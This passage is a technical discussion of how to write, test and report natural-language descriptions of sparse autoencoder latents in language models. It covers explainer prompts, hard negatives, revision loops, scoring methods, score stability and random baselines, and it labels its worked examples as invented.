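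**Near misses** are easier to find, because the encoder computes a raw value for each latent before it sets most of these values to zero. Raw values of −0.05 and −6 both produce an activation of zero, but in the first case a slightly different sentence might have activated the latent. In a TopK SAE, a near miss can have a positive raw value. The researcher can save the highest raw value in each negative context and mark the context as a near miss if that value is higher than the highest raw value in 99% of random silent excerpts.

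This check won't reliably detect absorption. The encoder may have learned to subtract a large amount from the "starts with S" latent whenever the word is "short", which would put the raw value far below zero even though the concept is present.

Whether absorbed contexts, where the latent is silent on a word that fits its description, should count against the description depends on what the description is for. If someone wants to use the latent to detect words that start with S, each "short" it misses is a real failure, and a description that omits the exception will mislead them. If the purpose is to name the concept the latent's direction represents, absorbed contexts are better set aside and recorded as exceptions, as in "words that start with S, except *short* and *small*". Descriptions should be tested both with and without near misses. A description that fails mainly on near misses probably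 has the right subject but a slightly different boundary from the latent's.

A researcher could use absorption to excuse any failure, which would make a broad description impossible to refute. The researcher should therefore set a context aside only after identifying the latent that fired instead. Suppose 20 negative contexts fit a description. In 12 of them, a specific latent fired instead, and another three are near misses. The remaining five count against the description whatever its purpose.

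## Writing a description from the three sets

Once the three sets are full, an explainer, either a person or a language model, summarizes the several dozen excerpts in a sentence. The same excerpts may lead to different sentences, depending on how the researcher arranges them and what kind of answer the researcher requests.

### Laying out the examples

Paulo and colleagues show each excerpt whole, with double angle brackets around the tokens on which the latent fires, and list those tokens and their activations after the excerpt. In one sample excerpt, the brackets enclose "over the moon", and the list gives activations of 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". This format keeps the text readable and shows the explainer which word activated the latent most.

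The explainer can also focus on the brackets and miss the words that matter. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe latents to search and compare large collections of text. They tell the explainer to also read the words before each marked token, because the latent may respond to a pattern that begins there.

In *C²R*, Jin and colleagues gave human annotators the activating documents in order of strength. A reader can then form a first hypothesis from the clearest text, but may force the weaker documents to fit it if they settle on it early. Putting strong and weak contexts under separate headings, as in *SAE Interprets MoE*, makes it easier to notice when the two groups differ.

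The instructions also affect how broad the description becomes. Jin and colleagues ask for a single sentence that covers all the activating words, so one stray activation can make the description broader. Paulo and colleagues let the explainer leave out uninformative examples, so the description could miss a real second meaning. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a short description and a list of the excerpts it doesn't fit. If those excerpts have something in common, the description needs rechecking.

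### Number of examples, extra information and cost

Paulo and colleagues measured the effect of several of these choices, using Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. Their standard prompt contains 40 activating excerpts with activation values. The table gives median scores, and a random description scores 0.51.

| Prompt | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 excerpts | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
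| 20 excerpts | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 excerpts | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 40 excerpts, no activation values | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 40 excerpts, step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Scores rose slightly as the number of excerpts increased to 40, then levelled off. Including activation values raised two of the scores by only about 0.01, but the values are very easy to include. They may matter more when the prompt mixes strong and weak contexts, because brackets alone make an activation of 0.2 look the same as one of 9.

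For step-by-step reasoning, the explainer listed a few of the marked words, then the general features of the excerpts, and then wrote a hypothesis. This took much longer and gave no clear gain. The explainer was Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, so the result may not hold for newer models trained to reason before they answer.

Paulo and colleagues also compared explainers. Descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human had median detection scores of 0.74 or 0.75, while those by the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.70. The human described only 100 latents, so small differences mean little. Still, a stronger explainer seems to improve descriptions only up to a point.

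They estimate that describing a million latents costs $200, which looks low. Forty excerpts of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens per latent, and at the price per token implied by their scoring estimates, the excerpts alone would cost about $440. Either way, writing descriptions is much cheaper than testing them. They estimate that fuzzing with 100 contexts per latent costs $676 for 100,000 latents, or $6,760 for a million.

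### Showing negatives or saving them for the test

One approach is to write the description from activating contexts alone and save every negative for the test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) does this in a method for economists who study survey answers and other text. The explainer receives the ten texts that activate a latent most, with the most strongly activating tokens marked. Another model then tests the description on texts set aside beforehand. All the texts come from the economist's own data, because a publicly available description of the latent is based on other text and may not fit that data.

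This keeps the prompt short and the test clean, but the description may turn out too narrow or too broad.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prompts an explainer with a latent's highest-activating documents and some of its lowest-activating ones. The prompt also states that some latents fire on a few specific words and others on most of the words in a certain kind of sentence. A rare latent doesn't fire at all in its lowest-activating documents, so they work as random negatives. If a latent fires somewhere in every long document, its lowest-activating documents contain weak activations, which an explainer could mistake for negatives.

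Jiang and colleagues show ten random activating excerpts and ten random silent ones, and ask for the most specific property that the first ten share and the others lack. The activating excerpts come from the whole activation range, so this prompt also reduces the bias towards the strongest activations.

Its weakness is that the negatives are random. Ten of them can show that a description such as "prepositions and articles" is wrong, but they will usually miss subtler errors. The clearest evidence that well-chosen negatives improve descriptions is still Bouanani and colleagues' work on image models.

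The researcher can use negatives for both the explainer and the scorer. If the store holds 20 negatives of each of the four kinds, the explainer could see five of each and the scorer the other 15, as long as no document supplies excerpts to both. The explainer's prompt would then contain 20 negatives, 15 top contexts and 25 mid contexts, which is 60 excerpts in all, or 1,920 tokens of text.

### A worked revision

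The following latent and its contexts are invented. Bold marks the token with the highest activation. The last three columns show which contexts fit each successive description.

| Context | Peak activation | New departure time of a delayed train | New time of anything whose timing changed | New, later time of a scheduled event or journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed: the 8:15 to Leeds will leave at **9:05** | 9.4 | fits | fits | fits |
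| Flooding has delayed trains to Hull until **noon** | 9.1 | fits | fits | fits |
| The delayed sleeper train will now leave at **midnight** | 8.8 | fits | fits | fits |
| The band postponed the concert to **May** | 4.2 | doesn't fit | fits | fits |
| The airline pushed her flight back to **Tuesday** | 3.1 | doesn't fit | fits | fits |
| The school moved the exam to **Friday** | 2.3 | doesn't fit | fits | fits |
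| They brought the meeting forward to Tuesday | 0 | doesn't fit | fits | doesn't fit |
| He put off the washing-up until Sunday | 0 | doesn't fit | fits | doesn't fit |
| The exam takes place on Friday, as planned | 0 | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
| Snow delayed the train to York | 0 | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |

In the three top contexts, the latent peaks on times of day, and the words before each time concern a delayed train. The first description is therefore "the new departure time of a delayed train", rather than the broader "times of day" that the marked tokens alone would suggest.

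The three mid contexts require a wider description. The concert and the exam show that the latent isn't limited to transport. None of the three contains the word "delayed", so the latent can activate without it. The exam excerpt doesn't show whether the school moved the exam earlier or later, so the description becomes "the new time of anything whose timing changed".

Two of the hard negatives fit that description, but the latent does not fire on them, so the description has to be narrower. The meeting is moved to an earlier time, which suggests that the latent fires only when the new time is later. Before adding this condition, the researcher has to check that the exam's new date, Friday, is later than its original date. It is, because the text before the excerpt gives the original date as Wednesday. The washing-up is moved to a later time, but it was never on a timetable, which suggests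 a second condition, that the event was scheduled.

The remaining two negatives don't fit the wider description, so they don't change it, but they do rule out alternatives. The exam that takes place as planned counts against "dates and times of events", and the train to York counts against "delayed trains".

The final description fits all six activating contexts and none of the negatives, but only one negative, the washing-up example, supports the condition that the event was scheduled. The latent might instead be inactive on that example because of the phrase "put off". The researcher can distinguish between these explanations by running the model on the sentence "The council put off the vote until Sunday", even if the stores contain nothing like it.

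### Revision loops

A revision loop automates this last step. An explainer proposes a description, a model writes text to test it, and the explainer revises the description using the resulting activations. In 2023, Bills and colleagues tried a version in which GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its descriptions of neurons, then revised the descriptions using the results.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a fuller version with GPT-5 in every role. It takes the ten strongest contexts from Neuronpedia and proposes several hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the latent. For each hypothesis, the loop writes a test sentence and measures the latent's activation on it. Then it takes one of four actions:

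- **Accept** the hypothesis if the sentence activates the latent strongly, as predicted.
- **Refine** it if the sentence activates the latent only partly.
- **Refute** the prediction if the result contradicts it, but keep the hypothesis for now and write a different test to find out why.
- **Reject** the hypothesis if repeated tests fail.

A final review can request more tests, up to a fixed limit, before GPT-5 combines the accepted hypotheses into a description.

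Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The loop tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". Another latent responds to locks in computer code, which keep parts of a program from interfering with each other. Neuronpedia's description was already about code, but the loop also tested "He turned the lock on the door" and recorded that ordinary locks don't activate the latent.

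Han and colleagues compared the two sources of descriptions on 12 layers of three language models, with ten latents per layer. They counted a sentence written from a description as activating the latent if its activation was above half the maximum in the ten starting contexts. On average, the share of sentences that met this threshold rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The correlation between predicted and real activations on other text rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

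The first gain partly follows from the method, because the loop keeps hypotheses whose test sentences activate the latent strongly, and the measure is also higher when activation is strong. The second gain is modest, and it comes from a more independent test. One turn of the loop uses about 26,500 tokens, roughly 20 times as many as Paulo and colleagues' 40 excerpts.

Such loops can also accept a description that is too narrow, because sentences written to fit a description can show that it is too broad but not that it is too narrow. Every sentence about the new departure time of a delayed train would activate the invented latent above, so the loop could accept "the new departure time of a delayed train" as its description without testing a sentence about a concert. Starting from top contexts makes this more likely. A researcher can reduce the risk by including mid contexts at the start and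 by asking for test sentences that fall just outside the description.

One can also search for activating text without relying on a description. *ContextBench* (2025) compares methods that alter a text to raise a latent's activation. The stored top examples of one latent suggested that it fires on recent celebrities, but text about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. For another latent, the altered texts showed that Neuronpedia's description was misleading and that the latent fires mostly on the number "1".

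*SAEExplainer* uses activations to train the explainer itself. The explainer writes several candidate descriptions of a latent, and another model writes texts to fit each one. Training then favours the candidate whose texts produce the highest activation. One latent was first described as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and no sentence written from that description activated it strongly. After two rounds of training, the description mentioned shipbuilding, commissioning and cancelled ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and every sentence written from it activated the latent strongly.

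Each candidate's score is the highest activation among its texts, so a description can score highest by naming one strong trigger and omitting the others. For example, the ship latent might respond just as reliably to other navies. Mid contexts about French or American ships would show whether "Royal Navy" belongs in the description.

### Latents with two meanings

Standard instructions make it hard to describe a latent with two meanings. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer not to list possible interpretations, and Jiang and colleagues ask for one unified property if possible. For a latent that fires on recipes and football reports, an explainer might then write "popular leisure activities", which also fits gardening and chess.

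It is better to sort the contexts into groups first and describe each group separately. The researcher should give a two-part description only if each group contains at least three contexts from different documents and no single description covers both groups while still rejecting the hard negatives. The invented latent does not meet the second condition, because one description covers trains, concerts and exams.

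A small sample can easily miss a latent's second meaning. If that meaning accounts for 10% of activating contexts, a random sample of ten contains no example of it 35% of the time, and a random sample of 40 contains fewer than three 22% of the time. When one or two contexts don't fit, the researcher should draw more contexts before deciding whether the misfits are noise.

The description should join the parts with "or" and give the share and strength of each, for example "recipes (80% of activating contexts), or football reports (20%, mostly weak)". Each part needs its own hard negatives and its own test on new contexts. Otherwise an explainer could fit every example by adding another "or" for each stray context, and the description would fail to predict activations on new contexts.

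Han and colleagues' loop can accept several hypotheses for one latent, so a description can have two parts. These parts don't always reflect two separate meanings. For example, Han and colleagues describe one latent as firing on the word "terrestrial" and, weakly, on "aquatic" when both words appear in the same list. Since the second response depends on the first word being nearby, it is better to record it as a side effect than as a separate meaning.

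### When to issue no description

An explainer will nearly always write a description if asked for one, so the prompt should allow "no description" as an answer. The researcher should also record the reason for that answer, because the next step depends on it.

| Reason | What to record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Too few activating contexts from different documents | The number of contexts and the size of the corpus | Run more text or another corpus |
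| Readers find no pattern, or each finds a different one | The contexts they read and the patterns they proposed | Try longer excerpts, or examine the latent's effect on the model's output |
| The description fits silent contexts about as often as activating ones | The failed description | Look for separate groups among the activating contexts |

A latent can have a clear effect on the model's output even when the contexts that activate it show no clear pattern. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description.

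The minimum score for keeping a description depends on how the description will be used. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training language models to answer questions about activation vectors. One of its training datasets includes only descriptions with detection scores above 80%, which left about 15,000 of the 65,000 latents in each layer. A strict cutoff makes sense for training data because a wrong description does more harm there than a missing one.

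On a dashboard, the same cutoff would leave more than three quarters of those latents without a description. A reasonable alternative is to withhold descriptions that score below 0.6 and mark those between 0.6 and 0.8 as tentative. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, a quarter of random descriptions scored above 0.58 in detection, so a score below 0.6 is little evidence that a description fits its latent.

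A list of tokens can replace a missing description. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five different tokens on which it activated most strongly in 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text. This method needs no explainer, and it labeled 99% of the 131,072 latents; the rest never fired. Such a list doesn't include a proposed pattern, but readers may still infer a wrong one. For the invented latent, the list would probably contain "noon" and "midnight" but nothing to suggest a delay.

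## Testing a description on held-out examples

The scorer tests a finished description on contexts that the explainer was not given. The meaning of the score depends on the scorer's task and on the contexts in the test. A score of 0.8 could mean that the description predicts most of the latent's firing, or only that the scorer can distinguish text about trains from text about mortgages.

### The main tests

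In **simulation**, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons, the scorer reads the description and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token of a context. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the recorded activations, so perfect predictions score 1 and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0.

Simulation is hard because the scorer has to predict exactly which tokens activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for web addresses that contain query parameters, the part of an address that requests specific data. Its description scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation.

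Simulation also uses more input tokens than detection. For 100 contexts, it needs about 105,000 per latent, compared with 17,000 for detection. The 105,000 figure assumes a shortcut that predicts all the tokens at once, using probabilities that weren't available from the leading closed models. Predicting one token at a time takes about 497,000 input tokens.

In **detection**, the scorer only decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a context. The activating contexts usually come from every decile, so they cover both the top and the mid store, and the non-activating contexts come from the negative store. EleutherAI's first version used 50 activating contexts and 20 random negatives. A scorer that accepted every context would be right 71% of the time on that set, so the researchers used balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), which gives such a scorer 50%.

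In **fuzzing**, the scorer sees contexts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. EleutherAI took seven activating contexts from each decile and marked the activating tokens in five and randomly chosen non-activating tokens in the other two. Because all 70 contexts activate the latent, this version tests whether a description identifies the activating tokens, but not whether it also fits text that doesn't activate the latent.

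The EleutherAI researchers found that the scorer failed badly on the wrongly marked contexts, even though the marks were random. Newer scorers may do better, but it's worth reporting the results for correct and incorrect marks separately, because a single fuzzing score can hide the fact that a scorer accepts nearly everything.

**Embedding retrieval** replaces the scorer with an embedding model. The score is the probability that a random activating context is closer to the description in embedding space than a random non-activating context is. Scoring 100,000 latents this way costs about $50, less than a tenth of the cost of detection.

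Embedding retrieval works poorly when a latent responds to grammar rather than subject. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "plus", both in sentences about installation costs and in sentences about potato bread. Its description, which mentions logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 in simulation but 0.43 in embedding retrieval, because sentences about potato bread don't resemble a description of conjunctions.

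**Surprisal** measures whether a description makes a context easier to predict. A language model computes the probability of the context x after the description z, and again after a fixed substitute z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The gain is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀),

and the score is the chance that this gain is larger for a random activating context than for a random silent one. Across 800 descriptions, surprisal scores had a correlation of 0.79 with embedding scores but only 0.15 with simulation scores.

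**Purity**, from Puri and colleagues' FADE, is high when the contexts with the strongest activations fit the description. Suppose a scorer rates five contexts, ordered from strongest to weakest activation, as yes, yes, no, yes, no. The share of yes ratings so far is 1/1 at the first yes, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. Purity is the average of these shares, 0.92.

If the description is "English text" and all the contexts are in English, every rating is yes and purity is a perfect 1. Purity therefore needs contexts that don't fit the description, and a second measure that penalises overly broad descriptions.

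Finally, in **generation**, a language model writes new texts from the description and the researcher counts how many activate the latent. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of descriptions didn't produce activating sentences. Generation needs no stored contexts, but a description that is too broad can pass. For the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "stop" would pass if the model wrote only sentences with "don't stop", which it might.

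| Test | Contexts it usually draws on | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Top contexts and random activating ones | A description that also fits silent contexts |
| Detection | Top, mid and negative | The wrong tokens in the right kind of text |
| Fuzzing | Top and mid, with right and wrong marks | The right tokens in the wrong kind of text |
| Embedding retrieval | Top, mid and negative | A subject that merely accompanies the trigger |
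| Surprisal | Top, mid and negative | The wrong tokens in the right kind of text |
| Purity | A sample across the activation range | A description that fits everything |
| Generation | None | A description that is too broad |

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgements. People used a four-point scale to rate how well each of 81 descriptions fitted at least five contexts. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings (correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding retrieval (0.32). However, rating how well a description fits one context doesn't show whether it also fits thousands of others where the latent is inactive.

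A sensible default is to use detection and fuzzing together, as Paulo and colleagues suggest, because detection checks the kind of text and fuzzing checks the tokens. A large gap between the two scores is also informative, as it was for the latent that fires on "is".

### Top-and-random sampling

Researchers who used simulation usually tested descriptions on a mix of the latent's strongest contexts and randomly chosen activating contexts. Simulating hundreds of contexts per latent took too much compute, so they used small tests. Adding more of the strongest contexts made the scores from these tests less noisy, but also biased them towards the strongest activations.

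The correlation adds to this bias because it depends mainly on the strong tokens. A token with an activation of 10 contributes about a hundred times as much to the variance as a token with an activation of 1. Weak tokens are also scarce, and a test with only five random activating contexts contains on average one from the lowest two deciles combined.

A more serious omission is contexts where the latent never fires, which make up over 99.9% of contexts for most latents. EleutherAI points out that a simulator could mark "stop" everywhere and still get a high correlation. For example, take ten contexts of 32 tokens, each with one "stop" on which the latent fires at the same strength. A simulator given the description "the word *stop*" marks every "stop" and gets a correlation of 1. Adding ten contexts such as "the bus stop was empty", where the latent doesn't fire, lowers the correlation to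 0.70.

Top-and-random sampling therefore favors descriptions written from top contexts. These descriptions do well on the strong contexts that dominate the test, and missing weak contexts lowers their scores only a little. Sampling by decile removes that advantage, as the comparison of top, random and quantile examples showed, but the choice of negatives can still change which description scores highest.

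### When the ranking depends on the negatives

The following numbers are invented. A researcher has two descriptions of the latent from the earlier worked revision, which fires on the new, later time of a scheduled event or journey. The narrow one is "new departure times of delayed trains and flights", and the broad one is "times and dates that have changed". The test uses 100 activating contexts (ten per decile), 100 random negatives and 100 hard negatives.

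| | Narrow description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| Activating contexts accepted | 71 | 90 |
| Random negatives accepted | 2 | 6 |
| Hard negatives accepted | 15 | 45 |
| Balanced accuracy with random negatives | 0.845 | 0.92 |
| Balanced accuracy with hard negatives | 0.78 | 0.725 |

With random negatives, the broad description scores much higher than the narrow one, because it accepts 19 more activating contexts and only four more silent ones. The hard negatives include meetings that someone moved to an earlier time, which fit the broad description but don't activate the latent. The broad description accepts 45 of the hard negatives, so its specificity falls to 0.55 and the narrow description scores higher, at (0.71 + 0.85)/2 = 0.78.

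That lead of 0.055 has a standard error of about 0.04, so another hundred contexts of each kind could reverse it. But the gap between 15 and 45 wrongly accepted hard negatives is far too large to be chance. The researcher can be confident that the broad description is too broad, but not that the narrow one is better overall.

The scores also depend on which activating contexts are tested. Suppose the narrow description accepts all 20 contexts in the top two deciles but only 12 of the 30 in the bottom three, while the broad one accepts nine of the ten in every decile. In a test with only the top two deciles and random negatives, the narrow description would score 0.99 and the broad one 0.92. The narrow description would therefore score higher than the broad one with top contexts and random negatives, lower with all deciles and random negatives, and higher again with all deciles and hard negatives.

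None of these scores gives the description's precision, which depends on the latent's natural frequency. If the latent fires in 0.1% of contexts, then in a million contexts the narrow description accepts 710 of the 1,000 activating ones and 2% of the 999,000 silent ones, or 19,980:

precision = 710 / (710 + 19,980) ≈ 3.4%

The broad description accepts 900 activating contexts and 59,940 silent ones, so its precision is about 1.5%. The narrow description is more than twice as precise, despite its lower balanced accuracy on the same random negatives. Anyone using either description to find text that activates the latent would mostly find text that doesn't.

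These precision figures are rough because they are based on two and six mistakes. With two mistakes in 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 7%, which puts the narrow description's precision between about 1% and 11%. The researcher would need to test about 4,200 random negatives without a mistake to show that its precision was at least 50%. At Paulo and colleagues' estimated price for detection, this would cost about 25 cents per latent, or $25,000 for 100,000 latents.

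Hard negatives can't replace random ones in this calculation, because the error rate on them doesn't apply to text in general. If the explainer uses any hard negatives to revise the description, they are no longer held out, so the next test needs new ones.

### How much scores change between draws

A score can also change depending on which contexts the researcher happens to draw. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* on two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 latents per condition and gave the explainer ten top contexts for each latent. Detection compared ten top contexts with ten random negatives. To test the effect of sampling, they randomly drew ten contexts from each latent's strongest 100, repeated this five times, and wrote and scored a new description for each draw.

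They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

The ICC would be 1 if every latent kept its score when the contexts changed. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as good. An estimate can be slightly negative when there is no sign of lasting differences between latents. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

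| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

When the examples were redrawn, detection scores had ICCs of 0.18 and 0.07, so lasting differences between latents explained at most a fifth of the variance. Based on the overlap figures, two draws shared an estimated average of fewer than one of their ten best-scoring latents, compared with about nine when only the wording changed.

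Changing the wording or the explainer affected detection scores much less than changing the contexts did. In one case, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that similar descriptions do not guarantee similar scores. A researcher choosing between two descriptions of one latent should therefore test both on the same contexts.

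Some of the instability comes from the test's small size. With yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten negative contexts, changing one answer moves the detection score by 0.05. That is about the standard deviation of the scores across latents, so one doubtful context can move a latent from average to well above average.

A larger test should be more reliable. If all the noise came from the choice of contexts, using m times as many would raise an ICC of r to

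m r / (1 + (m − 1) r).

Paulo and colleagues use ten times as many contexts. With that number, the two detection values would rise to about 0.68 and 0.43. This estimate is optimistic, since some noise has other sources, but it suggests that the original values shouldn't be applied to larger tests.

The redraw results for simulation and purity look partly like an artefact. Average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. Independent draws for 159 or more latents should give nearly equal averages, and the scores for two unrelated models should not rise and fall together. Some factor shared by both models in each draw, perhaps the order of the contexts, probably moved all the scores at once. Detection doesn't show this problem, since its average scores stayed between 0.60 and 0.63.

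The study also compared three types of SAE and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each choice. For detection, the corpus accounted for 60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus, the draw for 20% and 17%, and the type of SAE for 1% and 15%. On the other three measures, the type of SAE never accounted for more than 3%. The researchers call these estimates approximate because they didn't test every combination. Some of the corpus effect may be real, since a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. Still, if two papers use different corpora and different draws, a small difference between their average scores is little evidence that one SAE is more interpretable.

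The study states that it measures consistency, not correctness. If a test never includes hard negatives, the description "the word *stop*" could get the same high score on every draw even though it is too broad. The study also took its activating contexts from the top of the ranking, so it doesn't show how stable scores are when the test covers every decile.

### Random baselines

A score means little without knowing what a useless description would get. A simple way to find out is to shuffle descriptions between latents, so that each latent is paired with a fluent description of another. Besides scoring random descriptions, Paulo and colleagues described the latents of an SAE with random weights and neurons from the same model, Gemma 2 9B. For the neurons, they counted only the most active ones on each token. The table gives median scores.

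| What the researchers described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trained latents, with random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latents of a random SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, 256 most active per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Latents of a trained SAE, 16k | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Latents of a trained SAE, 131k | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The medians for trained latents are clearly higher, but individual scores need more careful interpretation. The middle half of random descriptions scored between 0.45 and 0.58 in detection, a wider range than coin flips on 200 contexts would produce. This is probably because a vague description can fit another latent's contexts by chance.

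In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used harder baselines. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but kept one part at or near its random starting values. In one version, the encoder weights stayed random and the SAE learned only its thresholds and decoder. In another, the encoder trained freely, but each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

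For each of 200 latents per SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 top contexts. The test set contained 50 activating contexts of varying strength and 50 random negatives. Average accuracy was 0.88 for latents with nearly fixed decoder directions and 0.90 for those of a fully trained SAE. With a random encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

The result for the nearly fixed decoder is less damaging than it sounds. Detection tests only where a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and this encoder was trained without that constraint. The decoder could also still change substantially. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 times the standard deviation for random pairs of directions.

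The random encoder is a better control for detection because which text activates each latent depends largely on chance. Still, 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, which fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' findings about random directions in BERT. A description of such a latent can correctly predict when it fires even if the model doesn't use that direction.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. Their interpretability scores come from a single run that used only random negatives, and hard negatives might have separated the trained SAE from the baselines more clearly. For now, a high detection score is good evidence for a description but only weakly supports the claim that training found a unit the model uses.

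### What to report with a score

Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, how they selected the examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. The scorer should be on that list too. When Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B score descriptions in place of the 70B version, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70. A useful report also separates the kinds of mistake that a single score combines. For the narrow description above, again with invented details, it might look like this:

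| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test and models | Detection, with the names and versions of the explainer and scorer |
| Corpus | 10 million tokens of web text, in 32-token contexts |
| Explainer's examples | 15 top, 25 mid and 20 negative contexts, none from documents in the test |
| Sensitivity | 0.71 overall; 20 of 20 in the top two deciles, 12 of 30 in the bottom three |
| Specificity, random negatives | 0.98 (100 contexts) |
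| Specificity, hard negatives | 0.85 (100 contexts, half with the same token and half with similar text) |
| Precision | About 3.4%, plausibly 1–11%; the latent fires in 0.1% of contexts |
| Baseline | Balanced accuracy of 0.52 for another latent's description on the same contexts |
| Stability | The score on each of five new draws |

To check stability across a whole SAE, van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with new draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the best-scoring latents from different draws overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. For a single latent, comparing the scores from separate draws is enough to show whether a difference of 0.05 is larger than the variation between draws.

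It also helps to publish a few randomly chosen errors, including both missed activating contexts and wrongly accepted negatives. In this example, a reader who saw a postponed concert among the missed contexts would know that the description was too narrow, which they couldn't tell from the sensitivity of 0.71 alone.

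## Checking what the stored examples leave out

The held-out contexts in a test come from the same corpus as the contexts the explainer read, so a description can score well and still be wrong about text that the corpus lacks. Researchers can check for this by writing new text and running it through the model. A description may also leave out how the latent affects the model's output, because contexts show only where the latent fires. To find this effect, researchers can change the latent's activation and read what the model then writes.

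### Latents that seem to represent reasoning

New text matters most when a word and a concept nearly always occur together. For example, language models that reason in writing often use phrases such as "wait" and "let's break down", which are less common in ordinary web text. A latent that fires on "wait" will look much like one that represents reasoning, and the corpus may contain few passages on which the two would fire differently.

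Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether latents that appear to represent reasoning really do. (The ICML conference published the paper as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*) They chose candidates by a method common in earlier work, which compares a latent's activations on reasoning text and on other text. The reasoning text consisted of worked solutions to mathematics problems or step-by-step answers to general questions. For each latent, they took the highest activation in each 64-token text and calculated Cohen's d:

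d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on web text) / pooled standard deviation

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 latents with the highest d. They found the tokens on which each latent fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text without reasoning. They tried single tokens, short phrases, and tokens with the words that usually precede them, and classified each latent by whichever insertion raised its activation most. The table covers 14 combinations from their three main models.

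| Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of the 100 latents, lowest to highest | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 23–66% | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6–16% | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 14–25% | 18% |
| Negligible | 10–55% | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45–90% of the latents responded to inserted tokens, a figure that combines the first three rows. But the small effects are weak evidence. Suppose a latent never fires on the original web text and, after the insertion, fires at a fixed strength in a share p of the texts. Then d = √(2p/(1 − p)), so d reaches 0.2 if the latent fires in only 2% of the texts, and 0.8 if it fires in 24%. If the strength varies, these shares have to be higher. The large effects are more convincing, but they still don't mean that the inserted tokens activate the latent every time.

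The latents in the last row needed a different test, in which Gemini 3 Pro read a latent's strongest tokens and contexts, proposed what it responds to, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first kind was text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half of the maximum it reached on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning sample that kept the meaning but lowered the activation to less than a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three of each kind.

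The researchers ran this search on 248 latents, and Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning latents. It classified 236 with high confidence as responding to something else. Many fired on openings such as "I need to figure out" or on formal phrases such as "We are given", whether or not reasoning followed.

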